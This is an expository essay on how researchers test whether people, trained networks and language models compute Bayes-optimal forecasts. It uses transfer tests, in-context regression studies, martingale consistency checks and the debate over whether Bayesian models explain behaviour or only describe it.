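Researchers can patch a small network, but not a person's brain or a language model whose developer keeps the weights secret. They can still change the task and observe how the behaviour changes. Two agents that behave alike under one set of conditions may behave differently under another, and how they differ can depend on their mechanisms.

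### The transfer test

A Bayesian forecaster combines a prior, a likelihood and a loss. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) base a test on these three components being separate. They argue that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak criterion for calling perception Bayesian, and show how an observer could combine perceptual cues almost optimally by a process that is little like Bayesian decision theory. Their stronger criterion is *transfer*. An observer that stores the components separately should adjust at once when one of them changes, whereas one that learned a table of responses by trial and error has to relearn the responses.

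Suppose that a counter and a table both follow the coin rule, and the supplier announces a switch to coins from the Beta(1,5) supply. The counter only has to replace (h+1)/(n+2) with (h+1)/(n+6), so after one head it gives 2/7. The table still gives 2/3, which raises its expected log loss at that forecast by 0.30 nats. Feedback will eventually correct that entry, but correcting it leaves the other entries unchanged.

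The likelihood could change instead. If an assistant reports the tosses and gets one in ten wrong, a reported head is weaker evidence. The optimal forecast of the next actual toss then falls from 2/3 to 19/30, or about 0.63, but the old table has no entry for unreliable reports.

Several experiments on people fit the Bayesian prediction. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes one by Hudson, Maloney and Landy in which participants first practised reaching a target in a specified time. They then chose their own timing under four new scoring schemes, where arriving in one time window earned 5 points and arriving in another lost 15. The best time to aim for depends on how variable a person's timing is, which participants could have learned during practice. They came close to the best times, and their results showed no obvious trend of learning.

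Hudson and colleagues also simulated a learner that shifted its aim after each miss or penalty. Its average reach times were roughly the same as the participants', so the averages alone would not have distinguished the two strategies. Unlike the participants' reach times, however, each of the learner's was correlated with the ones before it.

*Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results. Participants played a game in which someone throws a coin into a pond and they move a net to catch it. Five dots represent the splashes. The thrower's accuracy determines the prior, and the spread of the dots determines the likelihood. Participants trained on some combinations of prior and likelihood and then met a new one, with only a running score as feedback. To measure transfer, Lin and colleagues divided the change in each participant's reliance on the dots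 by the change that an ideal Bayesian with the same estimates of uncertainty would make. A ratio of 1 means ideal transfer and 0 means none.

In the first set of participants, those who trained on the combinations in separate blocks scored 0.59 on average, and those who trained on them mixed together scored 0.46, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone relying only on a memorized table would score 0, so most participants were probably doing something more flexible. In a second experiment, people did better with a spread of dots between two familiar ones than with a spread outside the familiar range, and were below ideal on both. Someone could handle the in-between spread by filling in the gaps between table entries, without representing a prior, so the spread outside the range is the more demanding test.

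*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* used a new, noisier likelihood to distinguish Bayesian inference from a look-up table. Lin and colleagues report that participants, who had to learn two priors at once, did not show robust transfer. When participants were told how the priors differed, they relied less on the noisier cue but still did not match an ideal observer.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, reversed the transfer test by switching people between two combinations of prior and loss that require exactly the same responses. Someone who had only learned good responses would have nothing to relearn, but someone who stored a prior and a loss would have to update both and might make mistakes in the meantime.

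A coin game shows where those mistakes would come from. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and a player sees some tosses and guesses the type. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 type by four, and each tail divides them by four. At first, the 0.8 type is three times as common and every correct guess earns one point. Then the types become equally common, but correctly guessing 0.8 earns three points. The best policy both before and after the change is to guess 0.8 unless tails are ahead. A Bayesian player who has noticed the new payoffs but still holds the old prior will count the factor of three twice, and will guess 0.8 even when tails are ahead by one. A player who has memorised the best policy will still follow it after the change.

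Sohn and Jazayeri's results supported Bayesian learning in an interval-timing task but not in a visuomotor rotation task. Researchers had explained behaviour in both tasks with Bayesian models, so a good fit had not revealed this difference between them.

### Why networks are harder to test

An experimenter can tell a person that the coins have changed, but cannot tell the coin network, which receives only tosses. The influence of its training coins is spread through its weights, so if a researcher gives it a coin from the Beta(1,5) supply, it will still forecast 2/3 after one head, as the old table does. The counter with its old constants will make the same forecast, and so would a perfect Bayesian reasoner who had not been told about the change. The failure therefore does not show that the network's original computation was non-Bayesian. The Tiger experiment by Kuo and colleagues is ambiguous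 in the same way, because the agents were not told that the hints had become more reliable.

Maloney and Zhang call an observer "imperfectly optimal" if it follows the Bayesian computation with a wrong prior, likelihood or loss. They don't treat a wrong prior as conclusive evidence against a Bayesian account. They would be more worried if their comparison test, which estimates the same observer's prior in two experiments, gave different results. The test works on a coin network without any announcement. If we assume a Beta prior, forecasts of 1/2 before any toss and 2/3 after one head imply Beta(1,1), so the forecast after heads-tails-heads should be 3/5. A forecast of 0.7 would mean that no single Beta prior explains all three forecasts.

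Changing the loss is easy for a forecaster but not very informative. A researcher can round the network's probability to 0 or 1, which gives the best response under absolute error. The table also passes this test, because the probability of the next toss is enough to work out the best response under any loss on that toss. In the experiments on people, participants had to choose the new action themselves, so their success is better evidence that they had stored what they knew separately from the old loss.

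A network can be given information about the supply by training it with α and β as extra inputs. It can also infer the supply from other coins, as in the problem of estimating the scoring rates of a whole hockey league. Cannella and colleagues prove that the exact estimator for the hockey problem adapts because its posterior over the league's distribution of scoring rates concentrates around the true distribution as the number of players grows. Similarly, a coin network trained on batches from many different supplies could learn to forecast close to 2/7 after one head, once it had seen enough other coins from the Beta(1,5) supply.

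Even this would not single out one algorithm. The error-corrector can adjust to the new supply by starting at 1/6 instead of 1/2 and dividing by n + 7 instead of n + 3. One head then raises its forecast from 1/6 to 2/7. A bigger table could also pass, because a new supply is just another training condition for a network that has trained on many. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that transfer in people is evidence about the strategy of a computation but does not show which algorithm the brain uses to approximate it.

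### Two optimal models and new tasks

We can learn more by changing the task when we want to know which prior a network has acquired. Suppose the training program draws two coins from the uniform supply, with biases 0.3 and 0.8, and uses only these for every episode. Two forecasters could now count as optimal, one for the two training coins and the other, the familiar coin formula, for the supply they came from. After one head they forecast 0.66 and 0.67, so a single head barely distinguishes them.

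The coin formula and the two-coin forecaster make different predictions for a fair coin. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the formula gives a probability of 1/2 for heads on the next toss, while the two-coin forecaster gives 0.30. The forecaster considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.8, and this record is far more probable with a bias of 0.3.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to transformers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network received up to 16 inputs **x**, each also a list of eight numbers. For each input, it had to predict y, which was **w**·**x** plus some noise, using the earlier inputs and their true values of y. The researchers drew *M* hidden lists from a normal distribution and trained the network only on tasks that used those lists.

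The optimal predictor for the training tasks is a weighted average of the *M* lists. After some examples, the weight of list *i* is proportional to

exp(−Σ_j (y_j − **w**_i·**x**_j)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, so lists that fit the examples badly soon drop out. For the whole normal distribution of tasks, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while penalising large coefficients.

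With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the weighted average, low on the training tasks and high on new ones. With more tasks, the transformer became more like ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More sequences made the transformer less like ridge regression below that threshold (at least from about a thousand tasks up) and more like it above, even though the weighted average would have had a lower training loss there.

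Raventós and colleagues call the second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian optimum for the training tasks. It is still close to the optimum for the wider distribution.

The network might simply be failing to store so many tasks precisely. To check this, Raventós and colleagues tested a predictor that uses a blurred version of each stored task, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They suspect that something in training favours simpler solutions. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, which is consistent with that idea.

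Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings. One of them, Balls & Urns, extends the coin problem to more than two outcomes. The network sees balls drawn with replacement from an urn and forecasts the next one. If there are eight types of ball and *k* of the *n* balls so far were of a given type, the predictor for the whole supply of urns gives that type a probability of (k+1)/(n+8). Wurgaft and colleagues call this the generalising predictor, *G*. The memorising predictor, *M*, considers only the urns used in training. They locate the network *h* between the two by calculating

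r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M),

where *d* is a distance between forecasts. The result is −1 for a network that matches *G* and 1 for one that matches *M*.

As the number of urns rose, networks went from memorising to generalising. But for intermediate numbers of urns, a network behaved like the generalising predictor early in training and like the memorising one later. A network's match with an optimal model for the whole supply can therefore be temporary.

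Wurgaft and colleagues explain the sequence by a trade-off: the memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks but is more complex. They assume that training favours simple solutions until enough data has accumulated to justify a complex one, and they model the network's forecasts as a weighted average of the two predictors. With three fitted parameters, this model predicts the forecasts almost perfectly throughout training, without using the network's weights. This is strong evidence about the function the network computes at each stage, but it doesn't show that the network contains two predictors and averages them.

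Their model also implies that the time before memorisation grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If so, part of the apparent threshold might arise because training ended before memorisation began. Raventós and colleagues had looked for such an effect by training a smaller transformer for two million steps, four times the usual number. Its threshold did not move, though no finite run can rule out a later return to memorising.

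### Consistency without a known prior

Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks behind a large language model's training text, so there is no optimal forecaster to compare the model with. Researchers can still test whether its forecasts are consistent with each other, as a Bayesian's would be. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the *martingale property*. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

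After heads-tails-heads, the coin formula gives 3/5. A further head would raise this to 2/3 and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average is

(3/5)(2/3) + (2/5)(1/2) = 3/5,

as required. Suppose instead that a model gives 0.6 now, 0.75 after a further head and 0.5 after a further tail. The average is then 0.65. The model gives a probability of 0.6 for heads on the next toss but implies 0.65 for the toss after that, although nothing distinguishes the two tosses. No prior over a fixed bias can produce this pattern. A researcher can look for such drift by having the model generate further tosses, feeding them back to it and checking whether its forecasts stay the same on average.

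Falck and colleagues found violations of the property in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't fall with more data the way it should in Bayesian learning. They concluded that these models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. Developers have released far stronger models since that 2024 result, so it doesn't show how current ones would do.

A violation rules out only a Bayesian who treats the order as irrelevant. A Bayesian with different assumptions could also produce one, for instance a Bayesian who expects people who type out coin tosses to alternate too often. That assumption might be reasonable for a language model trained on human text.

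Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a forecaster that always answers 1/2 has no drift. An error-corrector that always moves a third of the way towards the latest result has no drift either, but it gives heads-tails-heads a probability of 4/54 and tails-heads-heads 5/54. A Bayesian who thinks the order is irrelevant must give both sequences the same probability. The counter, the table and the original error-corrector pass both this check and the drift test.

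Ku and colleagues describe similar checks on GPT-4. For any two events *A* and *B*, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). GPT-4's probability judgments systematically broke this rule, in ways that resembled human errors, so it is hard to see them as reports of one underlying set of probabilities, whatever its prior.

### Errors and response times

Errors can distinguish the error-corrector from the counter. If the error-corrector rounds its forecast to two decimal places after each toss, its errors depend on the order of the tosses. With halves rounded up, it gives 0.89 after 18 heads and then one tail, but 0.91 if the tail comes first. A counter that rounds only its reported forecast gives 0.90 in both cases. A network whose small errors depend on the order of the tosses is therefore probably not a counter of this kind. A table learned from experience would instead make its largest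 errors on the rarest histories.

Ku and colleagues give examples from larger models. GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17 per cent when it was 29. A counting procedure would not be that much more accurate for 30, but a system trained to predict text might be, because 30 appears more often in writing. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could easily find an object with one distinctive feature. When the target was defined by a combination of features, they did worse as the number of other objects grew. They also sometimes attached one object's colour to another's shape. People make similar errors when they process several objects in parallel using shared representations of the features, so Ku and colleagues infer that these models do the same.

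Such inferences need errors that are large and regular enough to measure. Cannella and colleagues' transformer underweighted evidence on long sequences by a predictable amount. It was a good case because theory had linked this error to its architecture. If a network is within a few thousandths of a nat of optimal, its remaining errors may mostly result from accidents of training.

Psychologists also rely on response times. People are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly. Researchers have explained this by supposing that the second fact takes an extra step, because people must first recall that a canary is a bird and then that birds fly. Timing helps no more with a transformer than with the coin network, because a transformer passes each token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. A longer sequence takes more time, but the extra time doesn't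 depend on what the sequence contains.

Models that write out intermediate reasoning are a partial exception, because they can write more for some questions than for others. The length of this reasoning is an imperfect substitute for response time. Training can reward a model for writing more or less, and counting tokens doesn't show the fixed series of operations used to produce each one.

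## Whether a Bayesian model explains the agent or only describes it

Cognitive scientists were arguing about what a good Bayesian fit to human behavior means well before anyone compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents. The argument peaked in 2011 and 2012. Most of it also applies to networks, although training removes one of the main difficulties.

### Three ways to read a good fit

Suppose that after seeing h heads in n tosses of a coin, a person forecasts the chance of heads as close to (h+1)/(n+2), and does so for many coins. A modeller could use the formula to explain why the person forecasts this way. It gives the best forecasts if all biases are equally likely beforehand, and evolution and experience tend to favour good forecasts. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, call this a *teleological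 explanation*, the style that Chater and Oaksford call purposive. For Griffiths and colleagues, a Bayesian model is a set of claims about the problem people are solving, not the steps they take to solve it. They deny that people could compute optimal solutions to complex problems. For example, humans have about 1,000 olfactory receptors and recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, and exact inference over that many variables would take an impossible amount of computation.

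A more cautious modeller could say only that people behave *as if* they were Bayesian, and use the formula only to summarise and predict their forecasts. Philosophers call this instrumentalism. In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès recommend it for Bayesian models in neuroscience until such models also predict features of the neural mechanisms.

A bolder modeller could claim that the brain stores a prior and combines it with a likelihood. Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the neural version of this claim, the *Bayesian coding hypothesis*, which holds that neural mechanisms implement probability distributions and compute over them by something close to Bayes' rule. Supporters of *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain keeps predicting its own inputs and passes on the errors, often make similarly ambitious claims. Fink and Zednik, in *Meeting in the Dark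 Room*, observe that many of them answer questions at all three of Marr's levels, whereas rational analysis is confined to the computational level.

The person's forecasts fit all three readings equally well. The as-if reading needs no further evidence. The teleological reading needs a reason to think that the forecasts depend on the problem, meaning that a different supply of coins would have led to different forecasts. The mechanistic reading needs evidence about the person's representations and processes.

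### Models without mechanisms

Jones and Love's *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) criticised Bayesian theories that ignore mechanism. Love (2015) summarises the objection in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*. Theorists who look only at the environment discard evidence from physiology, brain imaging, response times, known biases and much of child development. With so few constraints, their theories become somewhat arbitrary despite their mathematical elegance. Evolution also gives less support to the assumption that behaviour is optimal than it seems to, because natural selection has to start from the existing gene pool, every intermediate form has to reproduce, and mechanisms use energy and time. Analyses of optimal behaviour usually leave out these constraints.

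Chater and other leading Bayesians replied that the Bayesian fundamentalists Jones and Love described did not exist. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, found this hard to reconcile with Anderson's description of rational analysis, which "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside".

Griffiths and colleagues gave a fuller answer by extending Marr's comparison with bird flight. A physicist might model flight with aerodynamics and a biologist with muscles and bones. If the biologist's model fits the data better, that is no reason to reject the physicist's, because the two models answer different questions. A correct mechanistic model should fit better, since it also captures the deviations that the mechanism causes. Griffiths and colleagues also argued that even if scientists identified every process behind human behaviour, people could still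 ask why the mind uses these mechanisms and whether a simple theory unites them.

One example is the perceptual magnet effect, in which two speech sounds seem more alike than they are when both are close to a typical example of a category. Several models with different mechanisms had already reproduced the effect. A Bayesian analysis explained why they all succeeded by showing that they approximated the same optimal solution.

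This is a good defence of asking "why" as well as "how", but it assumes that the modeller has identified the right problem. The second major criticism was about this assumption.

### Priors adjusted until the model fits

Bowers and Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that modellers can change the prior, the likelihood or the loss until the optimal behaviour matches the data. If people had behaved differently, someone would have built another Bayesian model under which that behaviour was optimal.

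Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) discuss a case in which a Bayesian explanation relies heavily on an added assumption. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The logically correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that people are reducing their uncertainty in a Bayesian way, on the assumption that vowels and even numbers are rare. Typical values for the assumed probabilities are 0.22 for vowels and 0.27 for even numbers.

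Suppose these values apply, and that there are equal odds that the rule holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. Turning over the even number then gives an average of 0.27 bits of information about which is true, and turning over the odd number gives 0.12. If the probabilities were 0.5 for vowels and 0.6 for even numbers, the even number would give 0.09 bits and the odd number 0.31, and the two most informative cards would be the logically correct ones. Whether people's usual choice counts as optimal therefore depends on the rarity assumption, which needs its own defence because half of all whole numbers are even.

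Bowers and Davis give two more examples. In both, the supporting assumptions seemed open to change, while the claim of near-optimal performance stayed fixed. To explain how people decide whether a string of letters is a word, Norris's Bayesian Reader, a model of word recognition, assumed that memory contains "virtual nonwords" for comparison. A later version used a different method. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson improved the fit of their model of motion perception by adding a function that converts image contrast into perceived contrast.

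Griffiths and colleagues reply that critics should distinguish a framework from a model. A framework, such as the germ theory of disease, is a general perspective with tools for building models. No single experiment refutes it, and scientists judge it by whether its models lead to new discoveries. A model of a particular task makes predictions that experiments can show to be wrong. They add that designers of neural networks also have many free choices, including the architecture, the learning rule and the training data, whereas a Bayesian modeller has to state the assumptions. Some modellers measure their priors. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), for example, estimated the real distributions of the quantities that people had to predict and derived the model's predictions from them.

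The coin example partly supports both sides. Suppose a person puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any toss and at 0.6 after one head. A Beta(2,2) prior makes both forecasts optimal. But a forecast of 0.8 after a second head would rule out every Bayesian model in which the coin has a fixed bias, because the first two forecasts force the third to lie between 0.6 and about 0.73 in any such model.

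If a person's predictions look suboptimal, a modeller can still call them optimal by supposing that the person expects streaks, and some assumption of this kind is always available. Multiplying any forecaster's probabilities along each possible sequence gives a probability distribution over sequences, and the forecaster is optimal for that distribution under the log loss. Every forecaster is therefore optimal for some task, so optimality explains behaviour only if there is independent evidence that the task is the right one.

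Non-Bayesian models are similarly flexible. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes an experiment by Cooper, Yule and Fox in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. A Bayesian model, an associative model and a hypothesis-testing model all reproduced the main effects once the researchers had added assumptions to each. The Bayesian model needed low initial probabilities for the symptoms and a bias towards confirming evidence. The associative model needed strongly negative initial associations and some noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a confirmatory strategy and a memory that decayed. This supports Griffiths and colleagues' point that flexibility is not unique to Bayesian models, and it means that a good fit was weak evidence for any of the three.

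### What changes when the agent is a trained network

The objection that a modeller can adjust the prior to fit an agent's behaviour doesn't apply to a network trained to predict coin flips, because its designers know the task distribution and the loss. Suppose the coins' biases are drawn uniformly, and the network predicts heads with probability 0.6 after seeing one head. The optimal prediction is 2/3, so the network's expected log loss is about 0.01 nats above the minimum. A Beta(2,2) prior would produce the 0.6, but the network still wouldn't be optimal for the task it was trained on.

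Researchers can also test the teleological explanation in a network by changing the supply of coins and training again. With people, the explanation depends on a history of evolution and learning that researchers mostly can't observe or repeat. If the task explains the behaviour, the network's forecast probability of another head after seeing one should fall from 2/3 to 2/7 when the supply changes from uniform to Beta(1,5). Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on several different supplies, and each came close to the optimum for its own supply, which is direct evidence that the task shaped the behaviour.

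Knowing the training distribution doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of how an agent will behave. Binz and colleagues describe experiments in which Kumar and others trained agents only on tasks generated by simple abstract rules. The agents did better on tasks without such structure, although they had never trained on them, while people found the structured tasks easier. Someone reasoning only from the training distribution would have expected the agents to do better on the structured tasks too.

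Knowing the objective also isn't enough to identify the algorithm, since the counter and the error-corrector both minimise the same loss. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point using a result by Shi and others about *exemplar models*, an old type of psychological model in which people store past examples and recall those that resemble the current case. Some of these models approximate Bayesian inference. Although the proof uses a prior and a likelihood, the procedure uses only memory and similarity. So Griffiths and colleagues, who defend Bayesian explanation, still don't infer a Bayesian algorithm from Bayesian behaviour.

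### Can a network replace the Bayesian model?

Binz and colleagues propose using meta-learned networks in place of hand-written Bayesian models of human behaviour. A fully trained network should make nearly the same predictions as the Bayesian model for the same task, so it can capture any behaviour that the Bayesian model captures. They accept that when two theories make identical predictions, the newer one bears the burden of proof, and they argue that meta-learned networks have four advantages.

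One advantage of training a network is that it can approximate the optimum when exact inference would take too much computation, although other approximation methods can too. A more distinctive advantage, familiar from prior-data fitted networks, is that training needs only samples from the task distribution. When Lucas and colleagues modelled how people learn the relation between two quantities, they had to write down a prior. They assumed that 98.8 per cent of relations are linear, 1.1 per cent quadratic and 0.1 per cent nonlinear in some other way. The model worked well, but nobody knows how common such relations are in the world. A researcher could instead train a network on a large collection of real problems. Choosing the collection still involves an assumption, but other people can inspect the choice.

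Researchers can also restrict a network's size to study limited reasoners. Dasgupta and colleagues found that a network with a single hidden unit reproduced several human biases, including the neglect of base rates. Finally, researchers can build facts about the brain into a network's design. Wang and colleagues modelled the prefrontal cortex as a network whose connections change slowly under the influence of dopamine. Their agent reproduced the puzzling finding that dopamine signals reflect values an animal has inferred as well as values it has experienced.

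A network trained to compute the same function as a Bayesian model arguably explains less. The formula (h+1)/(n+2), which gives the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses, shows why each further toss moves the forecast less, and researchers can derive new predictions from it. A list of several thousand weights offers neither benefit. Binz and colleagues largely concede this, calling the lack of an inspectable solution perhaps the greatest drawback of meta-learning. They add that every change of assumption requires retraining and that networks sometimes fail to find the optimum. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the networks that best match human behaviour will have no theoretical value unless researchers can interpret them.

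The strength of the objection depends on what the network is supposed to explain. A teleological explanation appeals to the task and the loss, which are the same whether a formula or a network calculates the optimum. The network therefore adds nothing to the explanation for the coin, which has a formula, but where no formula exists, it supplies predictions that the explanation would otherwise lack. If people then behave differently from the network, either the people or the network may be falling short of the optimum, and there may be no exact answer to show which.

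A network could explain mechanism better than a formula because it has internal states and processes, but researchers would have to show that these resemble the ones in people. A network trained to imitate people's answers, as Centaur was, explains less teleologically, because its objective was to copy their behaviour rather than solve the problem they faced. Binz and colleagues conclude that meta-learning will complement Bayesian inference rather than replace it. Their argument is convincing for predictions, but it doesn't make the two kinds of model interchangeable as explanations.

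### Errors predicted from next-word training

Ku and colleagues argue for analyzing language models at the computational level because, they say, the training objective is the part people understand best. Their main example is work by McCoy and colleagues (2024), who used the objective to predict the errors it should cause. A system trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where the answer is fixed and its frequency shouldn't matter.

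Suppose a model is counting a list of 29 letters, and its evidence favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If 30 is ten times as common as 29 in writing, then by Bayes' rule the combined odds favour 30 by ten to three. The prior that usually helps the model predict text leads it to the wrong answer here.

GPT-4's large difference in accuracy between lists of 30 and 29 letters fits this prediction. So does its performance on a simple cipher, where it decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have since released far stronger models, so these figures shouldn't be used to judge the accuracy of current systems. Developers also now train models to follow instructions and reason step by step, which makes next-token prediction a less complete description of the objective.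 Ku and colleagues report that language models chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reasoned in text, but that without written reasoning their choices were noisy and sometimes didn't depend on the probabilities at all.

The analysis is still a good example of what a computational-level account can do, because it predicted where a system would fail. Post hoc accounts of optimal behaviour rarely make predictions that could turn out wrong. The analysis doesn't show how GPT-4 counted or decoded, since many procedures could favour common answers when the evidence is uncertain.

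A language model's task distribution is also less well known than a coin network's, partly because companies often keep the training data private. Some researchers therefore infer a model's priors from its answers. Griffiths and others, for instance, fitted a simple Bayesian model to GPT-4's predictions to recover its implicit expectations about how long things last. Such estimates are useful, but they bring back the problem Bowers and Davis raised, because the same answers are used both to infer the prior and as evidence for the Bayesian model.

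### Linking the levels

In resource-rational analysis, a programme associated with Lieder and Griffiths, researchers look for the best use of limited time, memory and computation. According to Ku and colleagues, researchers using this approach identify possible algorithms from how behaviour departs from the ideal.

Probability matching is an example. When one option is rewarded on 70 per cent of trials and the other on 30 per cent, people often choose the first about 70 per cent of the time, although always choosing it would bring more rewards. Vul and colleagues proposed that people draw a single sample from their posterior and act on it. This gives the right answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for always choosing the better option. Following the majority of three samples raises this only to 61 per cent, so stopping at one can be sensible if each sample takes time or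 effort. Bowers and Davis had explained matching by a rule of repeating a choice until it fails. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a similar rule can produce samples from a posterior, so the two explanations may differ less than they seem to.

Love doubts that approximation can link the levels. If the optimal model rests on poorly supported assumptions, an approximation to it does too. People also fall short of the optimum for reasons other than limited capacity, and on some tasks more capacity makes performance worse. A single setting, such as the number of samples, is also unlikely to capture the differences between children, older people and patients with brain damage.

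He proposes starting from the algorithmic level, with a model that specifies particular representations and processes. Researchers can then compare it with optimal solutions and with brain data. Exemplar models and *prototype models*, which store a summary of each category instead of individual examples, had both fitted people's choices in a classic category-learning task, and psychologists had debated them for decades. Mack, Preston and Love (2013) found that the exemplar model's internal changes were easier to predict from brain activity than the prototype model's. As with the networks that behave alike, internal evidence helped distinguish models that behaviour alone couldn't. The method assumes that the right algorithm's states will show up in the brain activity that scanners measure.

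Cooper and Peebles want a stronger constraint, a *cognitive architecture*, which specifies the parts of the mind, such as memory and goals, and how they interact. They object that "sampling" is too vague to count as an algorithm unless the modeller explains how the mind draws the samples. They also note that Marr gave computational accounts of components such as the retina, while many Bayesians try to give one for a whole person. Their main example is ACT-R, an architecture in which each memory has an activation that determines how likely the mind is to retrieve it. The activation's starting level acts as a prior, and the memory's relevance to the current situation updates it. Since the same rules apply to every task, a modeller has less room to adjust them for one experiment. ACT-R's designers also split its single store for goals in two after brain imaging linked control and the state of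 the problem to different regions.

In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* (2016), Zednik and Jäkel treat an optimal model as a starting point in the search for mechanisms. Researchers combine it with rules of thumb to form testable hypotheses about the lower levels. Zednik describes two such rules. With the *mirroring heuristic*, researchers assume that the mechanism has the same mathematical structure as the model. With the *tools-to-theories heuristic*, they borrow algorithms from fields such as statistics and machine learning. Sanborn and colleagues used the second when they compared three algorithms for approximating an optimal model of categorisation. Only the *particle filter*, which updates a limited set of sampled hypotheses as each example arrives, reproduced the effects of presentation order seen in people.

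Zednik warns that these rules can lead to the wrong algorithm, and that proposing algorithms is much easier than finding out which one the brain uses. For a coin network, mirroring would suggest the counter, since its two numbers determine the posterior. Borrowing from engineering would suggest the error-corrector, which works like a standard running average. The optimal formula isn't enough to tell which one the network uses, but it helps a researcher choose which variables to look for in the network's state and predict how altering them will change the forecast.
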